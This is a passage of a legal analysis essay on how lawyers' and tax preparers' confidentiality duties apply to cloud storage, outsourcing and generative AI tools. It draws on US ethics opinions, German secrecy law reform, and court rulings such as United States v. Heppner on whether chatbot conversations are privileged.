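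The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Advisory Opinion #2012-13/04* (2013) allows lawyers to use cloud storage if they take reasonable steps to keep sensitive information confidential. In the New Hampshire Bar News' *Ethics Corner Article* (2013), the committee explained that the lawyer is outsourcing storage to a nonlawyer and must supervise the provider under Rule 5.3. The lawyer must know how the provider stores the data, where its servers are and which jurisdiction's law governs the contract, and ensure that the data is deleted from the cloud when the work ends.

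In New Hampshire, the lawyer must also decide whether the client has impliedly authorized the storage or needs to give informed consent. That depends on how sensitive the information is, how common cloud storage has become and how familiar the client is with it. The committee had similarly asked whether outsourced document review would surprise the client. Popularity is a better argument here than it was for email, because it is good evidence of what a client expects a law firm to do, though not of whether a server is secure. Over time, lawyers would need to ask fewer clients about ordinary files, though they might still need to ask about a trade secret.

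### The ABA's 2012 amendments

The ABA changed its Model Rules in August 2012, after most of these opinions had come out. Until then, the duty to safeguard client information appeared only in a comment, which told lawyers to "act competently". The new Rule 1.6(c) put the duty in the rule itself. It required "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access as well as disclosure, so it plainly covered hacking. The comments added the five factors for judging whether efforts are reasonable.

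At the same time, the ABA extended the comments to Rule 5.3 to cover outside services, listing document databases, scanning shops and internet storage together. Committees had dealt with these separately for nearly two decades. The shared list confirmed that lawyers must choose a cloud provider carefully and instruct it properly, as they must with any other outside helper. The three services did not necessarily need the same precautions.

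The amendments therefore recorded a settlement that the states had largely reached, and gave it more authority where a state's court adopted them. Adoption was uneven. New Jersey had not adopted the Rule 1.6 amendment by late 2013, according to Riker Danzig, although its committee had applied a reasonable-care standard for years. Illinois had only recently adopted it when its committee approved lawyers' use of the cloud in 2016. New Hampshire went further than the ABA, with a comment to its Rule 1.6 that names "cloud" storage as a place where lawyers must reasonably protect client confidences.

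### Lawyers were slower than their committees

The ABA's annual technology survey asks lawyers whether they have used cloud services for legal work. The earliest results below come from LawSites' *Lawyers' Use of Cloud Shows Big Jump in ABA Tech Survey* (2013) and ABA Journal's *Law by the Numb#rs* (2013). Results for the next few years come from LawSites (2016) and Idaho Business Review's *Significantly more lawyers are using cloud computing in 2017* (2017). The last three figures come from Gutierrez (2019), a repost of the ABA's 2018 report; Lemons, Grundy & Eisenberg; and MyCase's *ABA Survey Results Lawyers and Cloud Computing in 2020*.

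| Year | Lawyers reporting cloud use |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 20% |
| 2011 | 15.5% |
| 2012 | 20.9% |
| 2013 | 30.7% |
| 2014 | about 31% |
| 2015 | about 31% |
| 2016 | 38% |
| 2017 | 52% |
| 2018 | 54.6% |
| 2019 | 58% |
| 2020 | 59% |

The pandemic did not produce a rush to the cloud. The ABA's 2021 report found far less movement than the report's author had expected, according to an excerpt reposted by Christian. A separate 2024 survey, cited by the software company Intellek, found that 72% of small firms and 54% of large ones used cloud systems to manage their documents.

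Most of the hesitation was among lawyers. At least 19 states had approved lawyers' use of the cloud by 2014, yet fewer than a third of lawyers said they had used it, and that share hardly changed over the next two years. The surveys probably understate use, because some lawyers did not realize that web-based email counts. In 2016, 10% said they did not know whether they had used the cloud. But underreporting is unlikely to explain such a large gap between approval and reported use.

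Solo practitioners and small firms generally moved first, with 40.2% of solo lawyers reporting cloud use in 2013. They had the most to gain because they would otherwise have had to buy servers and pay someone to run them. It is harder to tell how much clients held firms back. Massachusetts's committee told lawyers to follow a client's instructions about the cloud and to get approval before storing particularly sensitive information there, so a client could refuse. But the New York City report predicted that clients' demand for quick answers would push firms toward the cloud. Large firms may lag in document management because their corporate clients impose stricter terms, or because they already own good systems.

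Lawyers who adopted the cloud often ignored the conditions. Kennedy (2019), in *Cloud Computing TECHREPORT 2018 ABA Survey Results*, was troubled to find that no precaution on the survey's list had been taken by more than 38.1% of respondents, and that 10.7% had taken none. ABA Journal's *Lawyers are failing at cybersecurity, says ABA TechReport 2019* (2019) reports that in the next year's survey only 35% reported using the most popular measure, an encrypted web connection. Many of the others probably had such a connection without knowing it, since the provider usually sets it up, but they were supposed to find out.

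A reader of Slaw's *North Carolina Publishes Final Cloud Computing Ethics Opinion* had predicted this. The reader wrote that lawyers "tend to ignore the conditionality in ethics opinions", noting that the ABA had approved unencrypted email for most messages and lawyers then used it for all of them. The reader suggested encrypting some documents before uploading them. If only the lawyer holds the key, neither the provider's staff nor a hacker who breaks into the provider can read the files. With ordinary cloud encryption, the provider often holds the key, so the lawyer must trust it not to read them.

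### A link without a password

In *Harleysville Insurance Co. v. Holding Funeral Home* (2017), the files were exposed by how the customer used the service, not by the provider. Harleysville was disputing a funeral home's fire claim in a federal court in Virginia. An investigator for its parent company put a video in a folder on Box, a file-sharing service, and emailed the link to an insurance-crime bureau. Months later the investigator put the insurer's whole claims file in the same folder so that Harleysville's lawyers could download it. The folder had no password, so anyone with the link could open it.

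The funeral home's lawyers subpoenaed the bureau, received the old email and used the link to download the claims file, which included privileged material. They did not tell the other side. In February 2017 a magistrate judge held that the insurer had waived both privilege and work-product protection, and compared its conduct to leaving the file on a public bench. The judge also ordered the funeral home's lawyers to pay costs, because they should have realized that the material might be privileged and asked the court. In October the district judge set aside the finding of waiver.

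Box had done what its customer asked. Investigating its encryption, finances and reputation, as the North Carolina draft would have required, would not have prevented the mistake, but a password on the folder or a new folder for the claims file would have. North Carolina's final opinion had warned about such weaknesses in the lawyer's own office. The case concerned privilege and work product, so the judges did not decide whether anyone had broken Rule 1.6. Still, a law firm that shared files this way would struggle to defend its efforts as reasonable.

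### Keeping up with the technology

New York's instruction to keep up with technical change also applies to a provider's encryption. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some widely used internet encryption. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three finished "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist such computers. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to complete the switch to post-quantum encryption by 2035.

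Opinion 842 doesn't require a New York lawyer to abandon cloud storage in the meantime. A long-term plan to replace older encryption doesn't by itself show that a particular provider's security is inadequate. But the lawyer is supposed to check periodically that the security remains effective. As part of that check, the lawyer can ask the provider whether it has adopted the new standards and, if not, when it will.

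How long encryption stays secure matters most for secrets that must last. Someone who copies encrypted files today can keep them until they can be decrypted, and a trade secret may still be valuable long after a settlement offer has become worthless. Arizona told lawyers to consult an expert because few could evaluate the cryptography themselves. The change in encryption standards also supports North Carolina's decision to drop its mandatory list. If the committee had named an approved encryption method in 2011, lawyers might soon have had to use an outdated one.

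## Secrecy statutes for German lawyers and American tax preparers

The American committees that approved cloud storage were interpreting a flexible standard, so they could decide that reasonable precautions were enough. German bars had less freedom, because a German lawyer who reveals a client's secret can go to prison. American tax preparers face a similar constraint, since a federal criminal statute limits what they may do with a client's tax information. In both cases an ethics committee could give advice, but only a change in the law could remove the risk of prosecution.

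### Section 203 before 2017

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for lawyers, doctors, tax consultants and members of several other professions to unlawfully disclose secrets learned through their work. According to the federal justice ministry's English translation, the penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine. The maximum rises to two years if the person does it for payment, for personal gain or to harm someone. Prosecutors can act only on request, normally from the victim.

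The difficulty was what counted as disclosure. In the reasons for its 2017 reform bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schutzes von Geheimnissen* (2017), the government took the view that a lawyer disclosed a secret by letting it reach someone outside the circle of people who already knew it or were entitled to know it. The lawyer's secretary belonged to that circle, as an assistant whom section 203 also bound to secrecy. A self-employed technician or a data center's employee usually did not, because neither was part of the lawyer's office. If such a person could learn client secrets in the ordinary course of the job, the lawyer had probably committed the offence, unless the client had agreed or another law allowed it.

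Legal scholars disagreed about this. Some counted outside helpers as assistants. Others doubted that a technician who maintained a huge database had received its secrets at all, because the technician could realistically see only a few samples of it. The courts had not settled the question, so lawyers could not be sure that hiring an IT company was legal.

The German government considered the obvious remedies and found them inadequate. A contract binding the IT company to secrecy would not reliably protect the lawyer, and the company's staff would still face no punishment under section 203 if they leaked client information. Consent had to be express and informed, which was impractical for old records whose owners could not be reached. If a few clients refused, the firm might have to run a separate computer system for them. The government saw some merit in the idea that clients consent implicitly,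 because everyone knows that a lawyer's computers need maintenance, but thought it too uncertain a defense to a criminal charge. Massachusetts's committee had relied on much the same idea in 2005 when it approved remote software support.

Lawyers used outside companies anyway. The Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf's *Merkblatt zu Inhalt und Handhabung des neuen § 43e BRAO* (2018), a regional bar's leaflet on the reform, describes the result as a grey zone. The profession's rule-making assembly had tried to deal with it by writing an exception into the conduct rules for *Sozialadäquanz*, meaning customary behavior that the public accepts. This was a sensible description of how offices worked, but the assembly had no power to amend the Criminal Code. The current conduct rules, BRAK's *BORA* (2025), keep an exception for office procedures only where the 2017 reform does not apply. (BRAK is the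 Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer, the Federal Bar.)

### What the reform changed

Most of the reform took effect on November 9, 2017. Parliament amended section 203 so that lawyers may reveal secrets to outsiders who help with their work, as far as using their services requires it. In return, an outsider who leaks a secret now faces the same penalty as a lawyer. If the lawyer failed to make sure that the outsider had promised secrecy, the leak makes the lawyer guilty of an offence too. A provider that uses subcontractors has the same responsibility for them.

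Parliament also added section 43e to the Federal Lawyers' Act, which governs professional conduct. The official text, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bundesrechtsanwaltsordnung* (2023), lets a lawyer give a provider access to confidential information without asking the client, on these conditions:

1. *Necessity.* The provider may have access only as far as the service requires.
2. *Selection.* The lawyer must choose the provider carefully, and must stop using it immediately if there is no longer any assurance that it will meet its secrecy obligations.
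3. *Contract.* The contract must be in "text form". It must bind the provider to secrecy, explain the criminal penalties, and forbid the provider to learn more than the job requires. It must also settle whether the provider may use subcontractors, who then have to give the same undertaking of secrecy.

The Düsseldorf leaflet explains how a lawyer might meet these conditions. Certificates, references and even online reviews can help in choosing a provider. An email satisfies the text-form requirement, though the leaflet warns that data-protection law may require something more formal. A bookkeeper may check a bill against the client's file but may not read further out of curiosity.

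The government wanted a strict test of whether disclosure was necessary. It reasoned that a company that only rents out storage space does not need to see client secrets, because the lawyer can usually encrypt the files. That comes close to requiring encryption for simple storage, whereas most of the American cloud opinions treated encryption as one possible precaution. The test does not, however, require a lawyer to hire an in-house technician just to avoid outsourcing.

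BRAK supported the reform but thought the word "necessary" too vague to define a crime. In *Zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schutzes von Geheimnissen* (2017), it pointed out that providers' standard terms often reserve broad rights to look at customers' files, and asked whether a lawyer had to search for a competitor whose terms did not. It added that cloud companies scan uploads for viruses, which might let their administrators see the contents. Parliament kept the word without resolving these points in the statute.

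BRAK was more successful on criminal liability. An earlier draft would have made it an offence to choose or monitor a provider badly, and BRAK welcomed the government's decision to drop this. The Düsseldorf leaflet still warns that a lawyer who breaks any of the conditions in section 43e risks prosecution under section 203 as well as professional discipline. That is probably too broad, because section 203 itself permits necessary disclosures and does not mention careful selection.

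### Foreign providers and services for a single case

Section 43e adds a condition for services performed abroad. The government's bill allowed them only if the foreign country's protection of secrets was comparable to Germany's, and the government expected that other EU countries would generally qualify.

BRAK called this test unworkable. It said that it was unclear whether a lawyer had to consider foreign investigators' powers to seize data, and that small firms could not afford expert opinions on foreign law. It also said that auditors' secrets lacked comparable protection even in France and the Netherlands, and certainly in the United States. The final text is somewhat more lenient. It waives the test where the secrets do not need that level of protection, and does not list it among the requirements that still apply after a client has consented to the service. For most client files, though,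 a lawyer who does not have the client's consent must still judge whether the foreign law protects secrets well enough.

German lawyers still need the client's consent for a service that directly serves one particular case. The Düsseldorf leaflet gives the example of translating a client's documents, which requires that client's consent even if the firm regularly uses the same translator. The same rule would presumably cover an outside team that reviews documents for one lawsuit, so a German lawyer would have to ask the client, as a New Hampshire lawyer would. Even with consent, the lawyer must select the provider carefully and have a written contract, unless the client expressly waives those duties.

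### Applying section 43e to AI

German lawyers could consider AI services under existing law. *KI im Kanzleialltag* (2025), a journal article on AI in law offices, treats section 43e as the legal basis for using cloud-based AI tools. In December 2024, BRAK published a guide to AI by Frank Remmertz, who chairs one of its committees. The Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg introduced it to its members as guidance on using AI under the conduct rules. The guide is advisory, and lawyers still have to check each tool themselves.

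A year later the Hamburg bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg) reported on a guide from the CCBE, which represents Europe's bars. According to the Hamburg bar, lawyers should not enter personal or confidential data into an AI tool unless they can rule out that the data will be reused for training. The risk from such reuse is greatest when other law firms use the same application.

The conditions in section 43e lead to a similar result. An AI provider's computers usually have to process a document in readable form, so the lawyer cannot keep it encrypted, as with stored files. The provider therefore needs access to the document to answer the lawyer's question. A lawyer would struggle to justify access for training the provider's next model, because that access is not necessary. A consumer chatbot, however secure, also fails the contract condition if its terms do not bind the provider to secrecy.

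The rule on single cases is harder to apply. A firm that subscribes to an AI service for all its work seems to be buying general office equipment, which needs no consent. But a lawyer who uses the service to translate one client's letters is using it as a translator, and hiring a translator for a single case requires consent even if the lawyer uses the same one regularly. Nothing in the statute settles which comparison is right. Until a court or the legislature decides, it is safer to ask the client before using AI for such work.

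### Section 7216 and tax returns sent abroad

The American statute, section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code, makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a taxpayer's return information or use it for anything other than preparing the return, unless the taxpayer consents or the regulations allow it. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to *IRS updates Sec. 7216*. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 for each unlawful disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year, according to Tax Notes' *When Is Consent Enough*.

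The detail is in the regulations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a new version in 2008, after leaving the old one largely unchanged for 30 years, and it took effect on January 1, 2009. The Tax Adviser summarizes the rules for sharing a return with an outside preparer and for sending Social Security numbers abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) covers sharing within a firm. Together they work as follows:

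| Who receives the information | Is the taxpayer's consent necessary? |
|---|---|
| A colleague in the same firm, in the US | No |
| Another US preparer who helps with the return but makes no substantive decisions about the tax | No |
| Another US preparer who makes such decisions | Yes |
| A preparer abroad, even in the same firm | Yes |
| A preparer abroad who also receives an individual's Social Security number | Yes, and the preparers must have data safeguards in place |

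An accountant in Chicago can therefore send a return to a colleague in Boston without the client's consent, but needs that consent to send it to the firm's own office in Mumbai. The client must consent knowingly and voluntarily before the disclosure, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A sample form, MY-CPE's *7216 Consent Format*, tells clients that federal agencies may be unable to enforce American privacy law against a preparer in another country, and that consent lasts one year unless they choose a different period.

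The Tax Adviser reports that lawyers and accountants told the IRS that foreign disclosures should not require special consent. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) preferred to rely on its own ethics rules rather than a criminal statute. It also argued, according to The Tax Adviser, that multinational companies and Americans living overseas already expect their information to cross borders. That is a fair point about those clients, but it does not cover someone who takes a wage statement to a local accountant without knowing that a person in another country will prepare the return. The IRS kept the consent requirement for everyone, much as North Carolina's bar had done for lawyers who used assistants abroad.

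The regulation still requires consent before information goes even to a colleague abroad, according to a copy on CustomsMobile checked for updates in May 2025. Guides for tax preparers published in 2026 also treat section 7216 as current law.

### Do tax preparers need consent to use AI?

The IRS has not formally decided whether giving return information to an AI tool requires consent under section 7216, according to Verito (2026), a company that sells services to tax firms. In June 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility published guidelines on AI as Alert 2026-19 (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that under the guidelines, firms should train their staff, handle data securely, vet outside AI tools and keep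 records of having done so. The alert also reminds preparers of the penalties for unauthorized disclosure.

Verito cites a June 2026 survey in which 60% of preparers used AI for tax research every week, up from 33% a year earlier. Much of that research may involve no client data, and section 7216 would not apply to it.

Advisers disagree about whether firms always need consent to use AI on client tax data. MY-CPE's *AI Compliance for CPA Accounting Firms* (2026) argues that they do, because the IRS has created no exemption for AI. AI Lab Library's *Regulatory Foundation, Our Actual Obligations When Using AI on Client Work* would allow a provider in the United States to process the data without consent if the provider is bound by a contract and makes no substantive tax decisions. Under that approach, firms would still need consent to put client information into public chatbots, or should forbid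 it altogether.

Neither is an official source. The strict argument relies on the lack of a special exemption for AI, but that does not prove that consent is necessary, because the regulations already let preparers share information with some American helpers without consent. The permissive argument works only if the AI company qualifies as one of those helpers, and only for tasks that involve no substantive decision, such as copying figures from a wage statement. Working out whether the client can deduct a home office arguably does involve one.

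Who runs the system also matters. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems* distinguishes between an isolated system that the firm owns and a system that another company hosts. With the firm's own system, the information may never leave the firm, but section 7216 still restricts how the firm uses it. With a hosted system, the preparer has to find out whether anyone handles the data abroad.

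Most preparers can avoid the argument by asking the client to sign a form, a small burden compared with a criminal charge. The AICPA recommends a signed disclosure for AI use, according to Verito, and the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin calls express written consent prudent.

### Binding the provider or asking the client

Germany and the United States started from similar criminal statutes but treated outside help differently. The German legislature concluded that firms could not realistically ask every client about every IT company, so it dropped the consent requirement for general services and made the provider's staff criminally liable instead. The IRS also dropped the requirement for much routine help inside the United States, but kept it for any return that goes abroad.

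The German approach protects clients who would sign a form without reading it. It also gives every German lawyer the same statutory reason to demand a secrecy clause, which should make the clause easier to get from a large provider than it would have been for a small firm in North Carolina. Enforcement is its weak point, because a client who never learns of a leak will not request a prosecution, and a German prosecutor may have little chance of reaching a provider's employee on another continent.

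The American rule is easier to follow, because checking whether a colleague is abroad is simpler than comparing two countries' secrecy laws, as German lawyers must. It also lets the taxpayer refuse, though the taxpayer's signature doesn't make the foreign office more careful.

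## AI chatbots and meeting recorders

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months lawyers were trying it on legal work. American ethics committees were not constrained by a criminal statute, as the German bars had been before 2017, so they could again ask what reasonable care required. This was harder to answer than it had been for cloud storage, because a chatbot's provider may use a client's information as well as store it.

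### What can happen to a prompt

When a lawyer types a question into a chatbot or uploads a document, the provider's computers process this input, called a prompt, and generate an answer. The provider may keep the prompt and the answer, and its employees may read some conversations, for instance to investigate abuse. Cloud companies could already keep lawyers' documents and have employees read them.

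Training poses a confidentiality risk that email, outsourcing and cloud storage did not. A provider trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well, and some providers include their customers' conversations in that text. Models occasionally reproduce passages they were trained on. A lawyer who pasted the terms of an unannounced merger into a chatbot would have to consider that the model might later reproduce some of them for a stranger, even if everyone at the provider acted honestly.

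This is less likely than it sounds for a passage that appears only once in a huge body of text. Jonah Perlin, who writes on legal ethics, argues in a forthcoming article that lawyers have worried too much about chatbots repeating secrets and too little about who can access the stored conversations. Leben finds this persuasive. In a 2024 opinion covering both risks, the D.C. Bar told lawyers to find out whether a product saves what they enter and whether those entries affect its answers to people outside the firm. If either is true, the lawyer may need to choose a better product, negotiate better terms or leave confidential information out.

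Stored conversations are also evidence. A court can order the provider to preserve them, or order the user to hand them over.

### The bans of 2023 and the contracts that followed

Samsung banned its staff from using public chatbots in May 2023, after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. Law firms worried that their staff would do the same with client files. In an April 2023 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute, 15% of respondents said their firm had warned staff against unauthorized use of generative AI, and 6% said their firm had banned it.

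Even then, firms were objecting mainly to the public products. In February 2023 the London firm Allen & Overy announced it was giving about 3,500 lawyers access to Harvey, a legal AI service built on OpenAI's models. In August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise and promised not to train on those customers' data, so firms could now get a contractual commitment that the free version did not offer. In the ABA's technology survey, 30% of lawyers reported using AI in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Better contracts probably contributed to the increase, though the tools had also improved and become familiar.

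The gap between consumer and enterprise terms has since narrowed. Leben points out that users of Anthropic's consumer products can turn off training, and that Anthropic and OpenAI say they delete a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. But a solo practitioner has to find the right setting and accept published terms that the provider may change, while a large firm can negotiate how long the provider keeps its data and reserve a right to audit.

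### When Opinion 512 requires consent

In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee was most concerned about self-learning tools, which may use what one user enters to answer another. Leben reads the opinion as requiring lawyers to get a client's informed consent before giving the client's information to a tool designed in a way that could let its answers disclose that information, even indirectly.

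Whether a lawyer needs consent therefore depends on whether the lawyer enters client information and whether the tool learns from it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for ways to cross-examine an accountant, without mentioning the case, has entered no client information and needs no consent. A lawyer who uploads the client's accounts to a chatbot that learns from them needs the client's consent. If the chatbot does not learn from prompts, that consent requirement does not apply, but the lawyer must still assess the risk that someone will gain access to the accounts.

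The committee applied the same reasoning even to a tool used only inside one firm. For example, if the tool learns from a drug company's files, a lawyer at the firm who represents a competitor might receive some of that information in an answer and pass it on without recognizing it.

The opinion also rejects consent through a standard clause in the engagement letter that authorizes the lawyer to use AI, because such a clause does not explain the risk to the client. The committee wanted the lawyer to explain why the tool would help, what kinds of information would go into it, and how others might use that information against the client. A clause can hardly cover these points if the client signs it before anyone has chosen a tool. North Carolina's 2008 rule on foreign assistants had the same weakness.

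Some lawyers read the opinion as requiring consent for nearly all AI use. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* summarizes it as recommending informed consent before a lawyer uses client confidences in generative AI tools, without limiting this to tools that learn. Another commentator, whom Leben quotes, extended the requirement to a firm's own "closed system". The opinion does require consent for a closed system that learns across matters, but it does not say that every closed system requires it.

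### Leben's argument from email

Leben's case for wider use starts from the ABA's 1999 email opinion. The ABA accepted the risk that a provider's administrators might see messages, because law and company policy limited what the administrators could do. Leben first argues that if a provider's access is limited enough, giving it information may not "reveal" that information, so Rule 1.6(a) does not apply. Leben's second argument is that if the information is revealed, the client has impliedly authorized this as part of the work.

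Leben describes a solo practitioner who pays for a consumer AI service whose terms rule out training on her prompts, limit retention and restrict outsiders' access. She turns off optional data sharing, enters only what each task needs, generally keeps highly sensitive records out and asks for consent when warranted. Leben observes that these may be more precautions than many lawyers took when email and cloud storage became routine. Leben thinks they are enough, but notes that current guidance rarely makes clear whether they are.

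The comparison with email works for storage and security checks, which a service needs to run. It does not justify training, because a provider that trains its next model on a client's letter uses the letter for its own benefit. Leben avoids this problem by limiting the argument to tools that do not train on client information. A second difference, which is harder to avoid, is that the 1999 opinion relied on a federal statute that restricted what email providers could look at. It is less clear how far that statute protects conversations with a chatbot, so the lawyer depends more on the provider's promises.

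Leben's other example also shows the limits of careful use. A personal-injury lawyer must summarize thousands of pages of medical records before a deadline. She puts the necessary records in a separate workspace, tells the AI to summarize them without real names, moves only the summaries to her main workspace and deletes the rest. These steps reduce how much the provider holds and for how long. But the provider still receives the records with the real names in them, so the lawyer has to trust it with the most sensitive version.

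Leben is nonetheless right about what Opinion 512 says, and right that clients in urgent or low-value cases may be hard to reach for consent just when AI would help most. That is a reason to discuss AI at the start of the case, in enough detail to be useful, not a reason never to ask for consent.

### State opinions

State committees have mostly taken a middle position. Texas's Opinion 705, of February 2025, warns lawyers not to retreat unnecessarily from technology that could save clients a lot of time and money, but it also stresses confidentiality and checking the AI's output. North Carolina's committee said in November 2024 that lawyers may use AI if they do so competently and make reasonable efforts to protect client information.

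The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (Opinion 202505, 2025) puts most weight on contracts. It distinguishes consumer products from those that offer "contractual assurances of confidentiality". A lawyer may use a consumer product, after changing its settings if necessary, only if the lawyer can reasonably assure that it will protect client information. Even with contractual assurances, the lawyer has to read the terms, find out whether the provider uses the data for anything else, such as training, and watch for changes. The committee took these checks from its 2012 opinion on cloud storage but said it did not regard the cloud and AI as equivalent.

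The Washington committee was less clear about consent. It says that a lawyer may not need to discuss AI with the client if the tool is designed for law practice and its contract protects confidentiality. But in one of its examples, Lola, an injury lawyer, uses a legal AI tool that her firm has bought, trained and tested. She never mentions the tool to her client, and the committee faults her for entering his information without informed consent. The committee does not say that the tool's contract was inadequate, so a lawyer who followed its analysis could be faulted for the same reason. It may have assumed a weaker contract, but it should have said so.

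Other states use stricter wording. California's bar guidance, revised in 2026, says a lawyer generally "must not input" confidential information into an AI tool that may present material risks to confidentiality or security, unless the client gives informed consent. A 2024 Florida opinion allows AI only where the lawyer can "reasonably guarantee" compliance with the ethics rules. Leben points out that this is stricter than the model rule, which requires "reasonable efforts". The Florida standard is odd because lawyers have never had to guarantee the security of their email.

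### AI that listens to the conversation

A meeting recorder is software that joins a video call or runs on a participant's device, records the conversation, and uses AI to transcribe and summarize it. It automatically sends the provider everything the client says, including remarks that a lawyer taking notes would have left out.

In Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, the New York City Bar Association said a lawyer must get a client's consent before using AI to record a conversation with them. New York's criminal law lets one party to a call record it without telling the others, but the association had already told lawyers in 2003 not to routinely record conversations in secret. The new opinion therefore applied an existing view of honest dealing as well as the duty of confidentiality.

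Asking for consent makes more sense for a meeting recorder than for a tool that summarizes documents. The client can easily understand the question, the lawyer can ask it at the start of the call, and a client who objects can have the conversation without the recorder. But a client who knows about the recorder may speak more carefully, and lawyers need to hear the awkward facts.

The client's consent to recording doesn't cover the other people on the call. In August 2025 a man without an Otter account sued Otter.ai, which sells a popular meeting recorder, in federal court in California. He alleged that the software had recorded him without his consent and that the company used such recordings for training. A lawyer who lets a recorder join a call with a witness could face the same complaint.

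A client's recorded call with a lawyer has a stronger initial claim to privilege than the client's private conversation with a chatbot, because the call is a communication between lawyer and client. But that privilege could be at risk afterwards if the recorder emails its summary to everyone on the calendar invitation, which may include an outsider who left before the lawyer began to give advice.

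### The ChatGPT logs

The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI showed how little control users have over a provider's records. *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, so they asked for users' conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted.

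The order covered free and paid consumer accounts. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers with "zero data retention" contracts, under which the company did not keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

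OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy had an exception for legal requirements. Conversations that a lawyer with a consumer account expected to be deleted might therefore stay on its servers because of a dispute that had nothing to do with the client. Removing names helps, but the facts of an unusual case may still identify the people in it. A protective order covered whatever the plaintiffs received, so the likely harm to any one client was small. Still, the episode is the best practical argument for a zero-retention contract, which leaves the provider with no conversations to preserve or produce.

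### United States v. Heppner

The first major ruling on privilege, Judge Jed Rakoff's *United States v. Heppner* (2026), concerned a client who had used a chatbot on his own. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding GWG Holdings investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was a target, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents seized his devices when they arrested him in November 2025. His lawyers claimed privilege over about 31 of the seized documents, which they said recorded his conversations with Claude.

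The government already had Heppner's notes but had agreed not to read them until Judge Rakoff ruled. On February 10 he ruled that it could, and he published his reasons a week later. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) incorrectly says the court ordered Heppner to hand over the notes.

On attorney-client privilege he found at least two of the three requirements missing:

1. *A communication between client and lawyer.* Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff said that this alone disposed of the claim.
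2. *Confidentiality.* Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff also quoted the January order in the OpenAI case, which found that users lacked "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they had voluntarily shared with a chatbot.
3. *The purpose of getting legal advice.* Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to do it, and when the government asked Claude for legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer.

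Heppner later shared the reports with his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged. Some of the information he typed into Claude had come from his lawyers. Rakoff held that even if that information had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by giving it to Claude and Anthropic.

Rakoff left open a different result if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. Citing *Kovel*, the 1961 case about the accountant, he wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. The lawyers' direction would help with the first and third requirements, but not with confidentiality, because the same consumer privacy policy would apply whoever had suggested using the product. A lawyer relying on this passage should therefore also provide a tool with confidential terms.

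The reasoning about confidentiality is the most vulnerable part of the opinion. The Texas Lawbook objects that it "proves too much", because email and cloud providers reserve similar rights to disclose what their customers store. Rakoff considered a related comparison, with cloud word processors, and answered that using such software is "not intrinsically privileged" either. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument that a letter to one's lawyer stays privileged even if the client typed it in a cloud word processor. Rakoff's first reason is stronger, since Heppner was asking the software for analysis and not writing to anyone.

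### Work product and people without lawyers

Rakoff also refused work-product protection. He assumed Heppner had prepared the reports because he expected to be charged, but held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports and conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the ruling surprising. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) protects material prepared for litigation "by or for" a party, whether or not a lawyer took part. Judges disagree even within Rakoff's district. He expressly declined to follow a 2021 decision that had protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that a magistrate judge in the same district had recently reached the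 opposite conclusion on work product in a civil case, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*.

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached the opposite conclusion in a Michigan case, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing a former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti held that the work-product rule protected this material and that Warner had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT. She would have waived it only by disclosing the material to her opponent, or in a way likely to put it in the opponent's hands. He added that chatbots are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

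Patti's ruling is weaker authority than its confident tone suggests. He rejected the company's request mainly because it was filed after the deadline, and gave his views on AI as an alternative reason. The order's most quoted warning, that the company's theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", came from Warner's brief. Calling ChatGPT a tool also does not settle much, because telephones are tools too and courts still had to ask who could listen to the calls.

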